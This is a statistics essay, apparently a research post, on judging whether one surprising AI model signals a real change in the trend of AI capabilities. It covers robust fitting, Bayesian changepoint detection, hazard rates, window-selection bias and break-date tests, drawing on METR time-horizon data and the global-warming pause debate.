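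The check also measures the surprise more accurately. An influential point pulls the fitted line towards itself, which makes it look less unusual on the finished chart. If the surprising model beats the original prediction by one doubling, it ends up 0.68 doublings above the refitted line when there are ten earlier models, but only 0.4 above when there are four. Measuring each model against a line fitted without it removes this effect. This is useful for the oldest model too, because the first point in an evenly spaced series has as much leverage as the last.

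Deleting several points at a time can test whether a trend has bent. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line with a line that bends once, using the record-setting models in METR's data. It refits both lines several thousand times, each time after removing a random 20% of the points, and concludes that the bent line fits better. The estimated date of the bend was fairly stable, with half of the estimates falling between February and May 2024, although 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

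A leave-one-out check is informative when many models lie on each side of a bend in the trend. When the newest model is the only evidence for faster growth, deleting it always restores the old line, whether the growth is real or not. A forecaster can learn from the check that the new rate depends on one model, but not whether to trust that model.

### Giving extreme points less pull

Least squares is the natural method when scatter follows a normal distribution, which makes very large deviations extremely rare. The fitted line therefore moves a long way to avoid leaving any point far from it. If the occasional wild score is to be expected, a distribution with heavier tails is more realistic. A common choice is Student's t, under which each point gets the weight

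weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + u²)

where u is the point's distance from the fitted line, in units of the typical scatter, and a smaller ν means heavier tails. With ν = 4, a point one unit away has a weight of 1, a point two units away has 0.625, and a point six units away has 0.125. Multiplying each weight by the distance gives pulls of 1, 1.25 and 0.75. If the typical scatter is half a doubling, a model's pull on the line is strongest when it sits one doubling away. A model three doublings away pulls less than one only half a doubling away.

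Median-based methods reduce the new point's influence further. The Theil–Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Eleven models form 55 pairs, and only ten of those include the newest model. If the first ten models lie exactly on a line with slope 0.75, the median slope stays at 0.75 however high the eleventh scores.

This protects the estimate from a fluke, but it also makes the estimate slow to reflect a real change. Suppose the rate jumps at the tenth model from 0.75 to 1.75 doublings a quarter, which shortens the true doubling time from 4 months to 1.7. The next three models then land one, two and three doublings above the old line. Of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models, 45 still lie entirely on the old line, so after nine months of much faster growth the Theil–Sen slope still gives a doubling time of 4 months. Least squares also lags, at 3.2 months, while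 the Kalman filter with the largest drift in the table has reached 1.7.

Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, compared the ordinary Kalman filter with two variants they built, one that caps the correction any single observation can cause and one that follows sudden movements more closely than usual. They ran all three on 10,000 simulated series of 50 steps, with a 10% chance of a disturbance at each step. The capped filter was the most accurate when the disturbances were bad measurements, and the fast-following filter was the least accurate. When the disturbances were real jumps in the underlying level, the fast-following filter did best, the ordinary one lagged, and the capped one could not follow the jumps at all.

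Like Chen and Liu, Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that nobody can tell a fluke from a real change at first, so an analyst can't know whether to use the capped filter, which suits flukes, or the fast one, which suits real changes. *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* (Ruckdeschel, 2010) combines the two approaches in a hybrid filter that handles both kinds of disturbance, but only after a delay. A GPS receiver, the kind of device the 2012 filters were developed for, can take several more readings within seconds, while an analyst who gets one new model a quarter must wait six months for two more observations.

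## The probability that the trend has changed: Bayesian changepoint detection

A forecaster can calculate the probability that the trend has changed instead of choosing one filter in advance. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a standard method. It updates the probabilities with each new observation, which suits someone watching AI models come out one by one. Most earlier Bayesian work looked for changes in data that had already been collected.

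### Run lengths, growth and resets

The method estimates the run length, which is the number of observations since the last changepoint. The forecaster can't observe the run length directly, so they keep a probability for each possible value.

Updating those probabilities requires the hazard rate H, which is the prior probability that a changepoint falls at any given step. It also requires a prediction of the next score for each possible run length, based only on the observations in that run. The prediction is narrow for a long run and much wider for a run that has just started, because a new run contains no observations and its prediction comes from the forecaster's prior beliefs.

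When a new score arrives, the forecaster works out how probable it was under each run length r. Call that π(r). Each run then either continues, in which case its length grows by one:

P(run length r + 1, all data) = P(run length r, earlier data) × π(r) × (1 − H)

or ends, in which case the run length resets to zero:

P(run length 0, all data) = Σ P(run length r, earlier data) × π(r) × H

The sum covers every possible earlier run length. The forecaster then divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and is ready for the next score.

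Run lengths are easy to misread in Adams and MacKay's version because the reset comes after the new score, which still belongs to the old run. A change that began with the new score appears as a run length of 1, because that run's length was zero one step earlier. With a constant hazard rate H, a run length of zero always has probability H. So before any new model arrives, the probability that it will begin a new run is H, whatever the earlier scores were.

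### From a changing mean to a changing slope

In the original method, observations scatter around a fixed mean until a changepoint, when the mean changes. AI scores climb over time, so each run between changepoints needs a line instead. Wendelberger and colleagues fitted each run of their satellite readings with its own regression on time, with an intercept, a slope and seasonal terms. Because their version redraws the intercept as well as the slope, it also counts a one-time jump as a changepoint. A forecaster interested only in the rate of progress should start the new line where the old one ended and redraw only the slope.

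Joining the lines violates Adams and MacKay's assumption that the parameters before and after a changepoint are independent, so their fast recursion is no longer exact. This hardly matters with ten or twenty models, because a computer can try every possible date for the bend.

AI models also arrive at irregular intervals, which affects the calculation in two ways. A longer gap leaves more time for a change to occur. If the hazard rate is 1 in 20 per quarter, the probability of a change during a gap of g months is

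H(g) = 1 − (19/20)^(g/3)

or 1.7% for one month and 9.8% for six. A longer gap also gives a new rate more time to move the score. If s is the usual spread (standard deviation) of a new score around the old line's prediction, and τ is the typical size of a change in the monthly rate, then the spread under a change that began at the previous model is

√(s² + (τg)²)

When g is small, this is barely larger than s, so a large surprise only a few weeks after the previous model is weak evidence of a new rate.

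### One model 2.5 standard deviations above the line

Suppose the models arrive quarterly, the hazard rate is 1 in 20, and the earlier scores give no hint of a change. A new model scores 2.5 standard deviations above the old trend line. If the trend has continued, the score comes from a normal distribution centred on that line with a spread of 1 standard deviation. If the rate has just changed, the spread is 3 standard deviations, and the distribution is still centred on the old line because the rate could have risen or fallen.

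The probability density at 2.5 is 0.0175 under continuation and 0.0940 under change. The ratio of these densities is the Bayes factor, so the score was about 5.4 times as probable if the rate had changed. Weighting each density by its prior gives 0.95 × 0.0175 = 0.0167 for continuation and 0.05 × 0.0940 = 0.0047 for change. The probability of change is therefore 0.0047/(0.0167 + 0.0047), or 22%.

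The ten-model series from the previous section has a scatter of half a doubling, which gives a predictive spread of 0.61 doublings. The surprise is then 1.5 doublings, meaning the new model's time horizon is nearly three times the expected one. A result this far from the prediction is statistically significant by the usual convention, but the odds are still more than three to one that the rate hasn't changed.

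This calculation leaves out the possibility that the new model is an outlier. If an outlier has the same prior probability of 1 in 20 and the same spread of 3 as a change, it explains the score equally well. Including this possibility lowers the probability of a change to about 19%, with 19% for an outlier and 63% for continuation. Adding a level shift with the same prior and spread would lower the probability of a change to 16%.

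The result also depends on the time since the previous model. In the version without outliers, with the same typical change in the monthly rate, the probability of change is 5% if a model that lands 2.5 standard deviations high comes one month after its predecessor, and 28% if it comes six months after.

### What the next model adds

The version with outliers can be extended by another quarter. If the rate changed at the first surprise, about 2.2 of the 2.5 standard deviations probably came from the faster rate and the rest from scatter. The next model should then land about 4.4 standard deviations above the old line, with a spread of 2.1. If nothing changed, or the first surprise was an outlier, the next model should land on the old line, with a spread of 1. A new rate change and a new outlier each again have a 1 in 20 chance.

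If the second model falls exactly on the old trend line, the probability of a change drops from 19% to about 3%. More than half of that 3% is the probability that the rate changed only after the first, surprising model.

If the second model scores 5 standard deviations above the old trend, on a straight line through the first surprise, the probability of a change rises to about 96%. Ordinary scatter almost never produces a score that high, so nearly all of the remaining 4% is the chance that the second model is an outlier.

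A second model exactly 2.5 standard deviations above the trend fits the pattern of a level shift. The method can only divide probability among the explanations the forecaster has listed, and the calculation so far doesn't include a level shift, so it gives a 62% probability of a slope change. A level shift with the same prior would have made the second score 2.3 times more probable than a slope change did.

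### How far the assumptions drive the result

The next table gives the probability of a change after the first surprise, using the version without outliers, for different hazard rates and different spreads under change.

| Hazard rate | Spread of 1.5 | Spread of 3 | Spread of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 37% | 20% |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 57% | 36% |

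Over these ranges, the hazard rate affects the probability of a change more than the spread does. A very wide spread lowers that probability because it covers so many possible scores that it assigns little probability to the one that occurred. A spread of 2.5 maximizes the Bayes factor for this surprise, but only at 5.5.

A spread of 3 is generous. In the ten-model series, it implies a typical rate change of 1.7 doublings a quarter, more than twice the old rate of 0.75. If a typical change is only as large as the old rate, the spread is 1.6 and the probability that the trend has changed is 18%.

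Whatever the spread, the Bayes factor cannot exceed e^(2.5²/2), or about 23, which is its value for a hypothesis that predicted exactly this score. At a hazard rate of 1 in 20, even that Bayes factor raises the probability of a change to only 55%.

The spread under continuation needs at least as much care. The forecaster has to estimate it from ten models, and accounting for that uncertainty gives the old line's predictions heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with eight degrees of freedom). A score 2.5 units above the line is then less surprising, so the Bayes factor falls to 3.3 and the probability of a change falls from 22% to 15%.

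### Where a hazard rate could come from

Adams and MacKay set the hazard rate by hand in their examples. They assumed one change per 250 observations for measurements from a drilled well and for daily stock returns, and one per 1,000 weeks for coal-mine disasters. An AI forecaster has far fewer observations, so the choice of hazard rate affects the result more. The forecaster can look for guidance in three places.

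**Past technologies.** AI Impacts, a research group, collected data on 38 technological trends and measured discontinuities by how many years early the progress arrived. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 1.4% of new data points were large, clear discontinuities, worth more than a century of progress at the old rate. Among trends with at least one such discontinuity, the share was 4.9%.

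Those figures, which look close to 1 in 20 or a little below, count jumps, while a hazard rate for this purpose should count changes in slope. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts also chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. An AI model a few months ahead of its trend would fall far short of the study's ten-year minimum for a jump. The two AI-related trends in the study, chess ratings and the image-recognition results around the 2012 program AlexNet, had no jump that large.

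Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. The trends cover anything from a few years to several millennia, so we can't convert this count into a rate per AI model. But it suggests that lasting changes are common enough over a technology's life that assuming a hazard rate near zero would be a mistake.

**Breaks in AI series.** Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, show how to learn a constant hazard rate from the series itself. If a changes have occurred in n steps, the estimate is

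(a + 1)/(n + 2)

In practice nobody knows a for certain, so their algorithm tracks a probability for each possible count.

The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed cover 26 models, or 25 steps. If the possible speed-up in 2024 was the only change, the estimated hazard rate is 2/27, about 1 in 14, and the calculation without outliers gives a 30% probability of change. In the same calculation, the probability is 17% if there were no changes (a rate of 1 in 27) and 40% if there were two (1 in 9). Even if there was exactly one change, the 95% interval for the hazard rate runs from about 1% to 20%, which covers nearly all of the table above.

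The changes in other AI series probably all reflect one event, so a forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places a break in April 2024, with the slope rising by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 it required to declare an acceleration. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of its four measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models.

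*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, provides a more recent candidate. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match human experts' results. By that measure, progress broke from its trend on 11 December 2025, and the doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. But when they scored the same runs only by the quality of the final result, they found no significant break. This series therefore adds either one change to the count or none, depending on which score the analyst uses.

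Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the rate of progress. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

In the historical data, trends that had stayed consistently exponential or linear were about half as likely to contain a discontinuity as trends with no consistent shape. This suggests using a lower hazard rate for a series that has long followed either shape.

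Several arguments point the other way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power. If developers can't keep expanding their computing power at the present pace, a downward change is likely, and a forecaster could anticipate it. If *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is right that progress will plateau without another breakthrough like reasoning, the hazard rate for an upward change is largely the rate at which such breakthroughs occur.

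Faster growth could instead come from AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, needed less than half the computing time of the expert baseline. But their tasks were small and easy to score, and didn't include choosing which problems to study. The compute-slowdown model explicitly leaves out the possibility that improvements in AI software speed up further improvements.

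These arguments justify separate hazard rates for upward and downward changes, with both set higher than an estimate based on history alone. A range of 1 in 30 to 1 in 8 per model seems defensible, and 1 in 20 is towards the low, cautious end.

### The case for a small update

The argument that one model should barely move the estimated rate of progress has three premises:

1. A single score is a noisy measurement.
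2. Lasting changes in the rate of progress are rare.
3. Later models will soon show whether the rate has changed, so waiting costs little.

There is strong evidence of noise, at least in measurements of the time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" after the Opus 4.6 result. The Decoder reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

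An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 0.7 doublings. Combining it with the 0.61 doublings in the worked example makes the predictive spread 1.5 times as large. The same surprise of 1.5 doublings then gives a 7% probability of change instead of 22%.

Opus 4.6 is an even clearer case. Its estimate was just under one doubling above the old trend, while its interval and the scatter from the example together give a spread of about 1.1 doublings. When a surprise is smaller than one spread, and the rate could equally have risen or fallen, continuation always explains it slightly better than change. So that score alone was no evidence of a new rate. Errors shared by all the models would make the true spread somewhat smaller, and the score could then slightly favor a change.

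Noise only weakens the evidence, though, so the forecaster's estimate stays close to the hazard rate they started with. If they already thought a change was likely, noise gives them no reason to think otherwise.

The assumption that lasting changes are rare is harder to defend. They may be rare at an average step, but the forecaster needs to know how common they are after a large jump. Grace found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a large jump, and concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material brought 140 years of progress at once. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

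The 14 out of 15 is the share of rate changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster needs the share of jumps that came with a rate change. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more in these trends, so the figures show only that at least 14 of the 88, or 16%, came with a change of rate. Many were not followed by faster progress. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and Grace says some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Grace also calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking. The link is still evidence against treating a big jump like any other step, and a good reason to choose a hazard rate from the upper half of the range when the surprise is large and well measured.

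The average forecast can move a good deal even when the probability of a change stays low. In the version with outliers, the probability of a change is 19%, and the new rate if the trend did change is about 2.1 doublings a quarter. The average over all the possibilities is 1.0 doublings a quarter, so the doubling time falls from 4 months to 3. A least-squares refit to the same surprise gives 3.7 months. Much of the difference comes from the wide spread of 3. If a typical change is only as large as the old rate, the average doubling time is 3.4 months.

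That average combines two very different possibilities. The forecaster thinks the doubling time is most likely still 4 months, but now sees an almost 20% chance, up from 5%, that it is much shorter. Anyone who has to prepare for fast progress should look at that chance as well as the average.

### False alarms against delay

The downside of waiting depends on how long it takes to recognise a real change. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) note in *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* that methods that wait for more data tend to be more accurate. Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to accept more false alarms.

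Adams and MacKay trace the non-Bayesian version of this problem to the statisticians E. S. Page and Gary Lorden. In Page's method, from 1954, an analyst keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The total goes back to zero whenever it would become negative, and the analyst raises an alarm when it passes a chosen threshold. In 1971, Lorden proved that for long intervals between false alarms, no method can do much better. If false alarms occur once in γ observations on average, the worst-case delay is at least about

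ln γ / I

where I is the average evidence that each observation provides after a change. Because of the logarithm, extra caution is fairly cheap. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of observations to the delay instead of multiplying it by ten.

To illustrate this for AI models, the table compares three simpler rules for declaring faster growth. The comparison uses the ten-model series again, with the predictive spread fixed at 0.61 doublings, and assumes that the rate of progress doubles.

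| Rule | Models per false alarm, no outliers | Models per false alarm, 1 in 20 an outlier | Average models needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model more than 2 standard deviations high | 44 | 29 | 2.0 |
| One model more than 2.5 high | 161 | 62 | 2.4 |
| Two in a row more than 1.5 high | 239 | 173 | 2.8 |

Waiting for a second model, rather than reacting to one above 2.5, adds only about six weeks to the average delay if one model comes out each quarter. When outliers occur, it also cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds.

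Wendelberger and colleagues found an even better trade-off between false alarms and delay in simulations. Each series had 270 points, one outlier and one real change. In their first scenario, the standard Bayesian method raised about one false alarm per series and took 3.5 points to report the real change. Adding an explicit outlier hypothesis cut false alarms by about two-thirds with no extra delay. A rival method designed to resist outliers raised even fewer false alarms but took 21 points to report the change. AI forecasters can add an outlier hypothesis too, but they don't have the 180 points of stable data that preceded the change in the simulations. If models came out quarterly, a 21-point delay would also last about five years.

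Even so, models can improve a lot during a wait of three or four months. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of computing time, the models improved fourfold in six months at the new doubling time, whereas they would have improved by about a third at the old one. The later scores also may not be on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian record that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

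Later models should show whether the trend has changed, which is a good reason to wait before announcing a new rate but a weaker reason to delay acting. With a 19% probability of change, acting now is worthwhile if a missed change would do more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Commissioning longer test tasks or bringing forward a safety review could easily meet that threshold, because both would still be useful if the next model fell back to the old trend. Rewriting a ten-year plan around a new doubling time probably would not, because one more model could move the probability to 3% or 96%.

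## Choosing the trend window after seeing the result

Analysts often look at the chart before deciding how much of a series' history to use. If a surprising model makes them wonder whether progress has sped up, they may start a new trend line where the points seem to turn. Choosing the start date this way tends to exaggerate the change.

Suppose an eleventh model joins the ten-model series, which has a scatter of half a doubling, and the true rate is still 0.75 doublings a quarter. An analyst could fit the last four models, the last five, and so on up to all eleven, for eight possible trend windows. Any window chosen beforehand gives the right slope on average. If the analyst always reports the steepest of the eight, the average slope is about 0.87, and the doubling time appears to be 3.4 months instead of 4. About nine times out of ten, the steepest window leaves out some older models, so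 the result looks like a recent acceleration.

The bias is worse when the newest model prompted the search. If that model is one doubling above an otherwise perfect trend line, the estimated doubling time falls only to 3.8 months when the fit uses all eleven models, but to 2.4 months when it uses the last three.

### Testing one date and testing every date

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to all the data and then separate lines before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the squared gaps between the data and the fit by more than chance would. When only one parameter can change and the series is long, the test statistic is the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error. If nothing has changed, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

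That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Richard Quandt suggested running the test at every possible date and taking the largest result. The largest of many results is often high by chance, so it needs a higher threshold, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the original table. The thresholds for eight changing parameters had been too low, so a test meant to give 5% false alarms gave 8.4%. Andrews also recalculated the other thresholds with ten times as many simulations. For one parameter, the corrected table gives these values:

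| Dates searched | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 40% of the series | 5.93 | 7.47 | 10.84 |
| Middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

The 3.79 in the first row is a simulated estimate of the exact value, 3.84. Analysts commonly search the middle 70% of a series for a break, which raises the 5% threshold to 8.68, so the estimated change has to be 2.9 times its standard error instead of about twice. If a long series has no break, someone who searches its middle 70% but keeps the 3.84 threshold will still find one about 40% of the time.

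These thresholds aren't exact for AI trend lines. They assume a long series and don't cover a change in slope over time, so an analyst with a dozen models should simulate the right threshold. The search also skips the ends of the series, where there are too few points to estimate a separate rate. In a series of eleven models, leaving out the last 15% means the search can't detect a break that only the newest model could reveal.

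### The warming pause and the warming surge

Climate researchers have faced this problem with far more data. The world's surface temperature seemed to rise unusually slowly for some years after 1998. According to Risbey (2018), more than two hundred articles had discussed a "pause" or "hiatus" by 2018, defining the period in various ways.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined a claimed slowdown in warming from 2001 to 2014. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, the warming rate fell from 0.017°C a year in 1972–2000 to 0.003°C a year in 2001–2014. If the old trend and scatter had continued, a 14-year period drawn at random would have had less than a 2% chance of warming that slowly. But researchers had picked 2001–2014 because it was slow. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 series with an unchanged trend, and 31% of them had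 a 14-year stretch that slow somewhere between 1972 and 2014. In NASA's record, the chance rose from under 10% for one random period to 73% for at least one period between 1972 and 2014.

Even these figures don't account for the whole search, because researchers also chose the 14-year length after seeing the data. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare the mistake to rolling two dice until both show a one, then announcing that the dice are loaded.

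They also found that analysts had exaggerated the slowdown by letting the second trend line start at a different height from the end of the first. A Chow test that allowed both height and slope to change gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for an American record. When they joined the two lines at 2001, none of the five records showed a change of slope with even 80% confidence. The study also found that the record heat of 2014 to 2016 was not evidence of faster warming.

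The debate then turned to whether warming had sped up. The year 2023 was the hottest on record, above the 99th percentile of what the existing trend predicted. Yet *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s in any of four temperature records. In the HadCRUT record since 1970, the best-fitting break was in 2012, after which warming was 53% faster. Because that date was chosen by searching the record, the increase would have needed to be more than 100% to be significant at the 5% level.

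Recent breaks are especially hard to confirm. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that for a surge starting in 2015, warming would have to be 133% faster for a test to detect it in 2024. For a surge starting in 2010, warming would have to be 84% faster to be detected by 2024, but only 39% faster to be detected by 2040. A test could also detect a smaller increase if independent evidence, such as satellite data or a climate model, suggested the starting date, because researchers would no longer have to search for it.

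So failing the test doesn't show that the rate is unchanged. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* objected that the expected speed-up was well below what the method could detect. In 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf, who had both rejected the pause, reported in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* that warming had accelerated. They estimated how much El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun had affected temperatures, and subtracted those effects. In the adjusted data, they found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records, even after allowing for the search for a break date. The unadjusted data fell short of 95% confidence.

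Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, judged the methods generally sound but noted that the tests ignore uncertainty in the adjustment. Robert Lund, one of the statisticians behind the 2024 test, remained less sure that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. People who suspected a surge in 2023 may well have been right, although the raw temperatures weren't enough to confirm it.

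### METR's doubling time from four starting dates

METR's time horizon series is much shorter, so the choice of window matters more. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for several windows on both its old and new task suites. The table adds a row for 2025, calculated here from METR's January scores for the year's record-setting models. The last column shows what a five-hour time horizon would become after a year at the new suite's rate.

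| Models since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 87 hours |
| 2025 | 147 days | 120 days | 41 hours |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the one-year forecast almost five times as high. Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up, but stayed far below what the trend since 2024 implied.

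A later start doesn't always give a faster rate. The trend since 2025 is slower than the one since 2024 because it leaves out the rapid gains made during 2024. It is also almost useless on its own, because on the new suite it is fitted to only four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5), and the usual 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 66 days to nearly two years. One commentary on METR's update put the doubling time for 2025 at about three months instead of four, and four models are too few to tell which is right.

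Changing the task suite had about as much effect as some changes of window. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, so the slope rose by 26%, even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the early end of the line and raised the recent end. The scores of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

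METR reused its old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is partly why the estimate since 2019 didn't change. Because those early points stayed fixed and the data covered six years, changes to the later scores had less effect on the slope. Longer windows have also been steadier as new models arrived. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, using models up to April 2026.

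METR was cautious about the shortest window when it had even less data. The revised version of its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days since 2019. The researchers had low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. If that trend held, AI might complete month-long tasks in 2027 or even late 2026, instead of around mid-2029.

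They also reported that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. That is strong evidence if o3 was the only model anyone would have tested. If any of the study's 12 frontier models could have prompted the same test, and their deviations were independent, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low is about 7%.

### Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong in the trend

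The score for o3 started an argument on the online forum LessWrong in 2025. One critic said METR's trend looked overfitted, since every model from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the line and the next record-setting model was far above it. The critic partly withdrew the objection after refitting the trend without GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave a doubling time of about 130 days since GPT-3.5 and put o3 roughly on trend.

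Removing two models from 2019 and 2020 made a surprise in 2025 disappear, because those early models have high leverage and lower the long-run slope. The choice of window therefore affects both whether a new model looks surprising and how far it moves the estimated rate.

The critic argued for dropping the older models because the AI industry had changed after ChatGPT, so they were not part of the same process. There are also practical reasons to drop them. METR wrote very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, and Kwa and colleagues report a jump in success rates between those tasks and the longer ones. The original GPT-3 was also no longer available, so they tested a similar model and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

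A member of METR's team replied that time horizons are noisy and show a clear pattern only over many years and a very wide range of task lengths. Differences in release timing, in how well a model works with METR's tools, or in how closely its training resembled the tests can move one point by a couple of months or a factor of two, but they average out over a longer series. Kwa and colleagues had also compared the recent data with the older trend and found that, without the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was only about 20% faster than growth since 2019. This gave little reason to put the oldest models in a separate era, although the check was done before most of the 2025 models came out.

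### When a short window is worth its extra noise

We can work out how large a change in the rate has to be before a short window gives a better estimate. In the eleven-model series, the standard error of the slope is 0.05 doublings a quarter with all eleven models and 0.16 with the last five, so the long window is much more precise if the rate has been constant. If the rate changed at the seventh model, however, the long window mixes the old and new rates, and the six steps between models before the change get 64% of the weight.

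The errors are equal when the old and new rates differ by 0.24 doublings a quarter. If the time horizon now doubles every 4 months, the last five models give the better estimate on average only if the earlier doubling time was longer than about 5.8 months. A change from seven months to four, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as possible for 2024, would be large enough, but a change from five months to four would be too small.

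This comparison assumes that the analyst knows when the rate changed. If they also have to estimate that date from the same eleven scores, the short window loses some of its advantage, because they will sometimes cut the series at a chance run of high or low points.

### How well the data locate the bend

The LessWrong analysis repeatedly refitted METR's series, each time with a random fifth of the models removed, which gives some idea of how precisely the change can be dated. The median estimate was 2024.31 (late April 2024), the 5th percentile was 2023.00, and the 95th was 2024.36 (mid-May 2024). The estimates therefore had a long tail towards earlier dates and almost none towards later ones.

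The analyst added these figures after a commenter who had experience with such fits predicted that the date would vary by several months. The middle half of the estimates fell close together, which supports the analyst, but the full range supports the commenter's prediction.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. Any two refits share most of their models, so their results are more alike than results from separate histories would be. For well-behaved estimates, statisticians correct for this by doubling the spread when they delete a fifth of the data at a time. A break date is less well behaved, so doubling is only a rough guide.

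The date also matters for explaining the change. Someone who had chosen September 2024 in advance, because o1-preview came out that month, could have used Chow's test with its lower threshold. But the best-fitting bend came more than four months earlier, and moving the test date to match it would mean choosing the date after seeing the data, so the lower threshold would no longer apply. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024 in a different index, which usefully supports the earlier date, though both series reflect many of the same models and events.

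The LessWrong discussion also turned to whether the test had charged enough for the extra flexibility of a bent line. A bent line can always fit at least as well as a straight one, and one commenter pointed out that the extra freedom could be used just to match the last point. The analyst had therefore used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalises each extra parameter:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

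Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the probability of the data under the best fit. A lower BIC is better. Another commenter thought this penalty was arbitrary and preferred to start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and update them with a Bayes factor.

The objection has some merit for short series. With 17 models, BIC adds a penalty of ln 17, or 2.8, for each extra parameter. If the analyst counts only the change in slope, the threshold for accepting a bent line is lower than Chow's 3.84, which applies to a break date chosen in advance. If the analyst also counts the break date, the penalty is 5.7. That is more reasonable, but it still treats the date as an ordinary parameter. The analyst could check this directly by simulating straight trends with realistic scatter and counting how often BIC selects a bent line.

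The Bayes factor automatically accounts for the search if it averages over all the dates that seemed possible beforehand. Suppose there were 12 equally likely dates, one of which makes the data 50 times as probable as a straight line does, while the other 11 make the data just as probable as the straight line does. The average Bayes factor is (50 + 11)/12, or about 5. Starting from odds of 4 to 1 against a bend, the probability of a bend rises to 56%. Using only the best date would give 93%. The commenter's method still needs starting odds, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

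### Ways to avoid the bias

The simplest protection is to write down the rule before the next score arrives. The rule should specify the start date, the models that count, the size of change that would matter, and whether the analyst is looking for faster progress, slower progress or both. Beaulieu and colleagues tested for both because their data had already suggested an increase, and testing the same data only for an increase would overstate the evidence.

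An analyst who has already searched for a striking trend window can include that search in the test. Rahmstorf and colleagues did this for the supposed pause in global warming. The analyst can simulate many series with no change in trend, find the most striking window in each, and check how often it is at least as striking as the one in the real data. The simulation should include every choice the analyst would have been willing to make, such as dropping the oldest models.

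Averaging over windows avoids picking a single one. The four windows in METR's new series have slopes of 1.9, 2.8, 4.1 and 3.0 doublings a year. Their average is just under 3, which gives a doubling time of about 124 days. This average isn't neutral, because the models of 2025 appear in all four windows and those of 2019 in only one. An analyst who averages should still publish the range, since doubling times of 89 and 196 days require very different plans.

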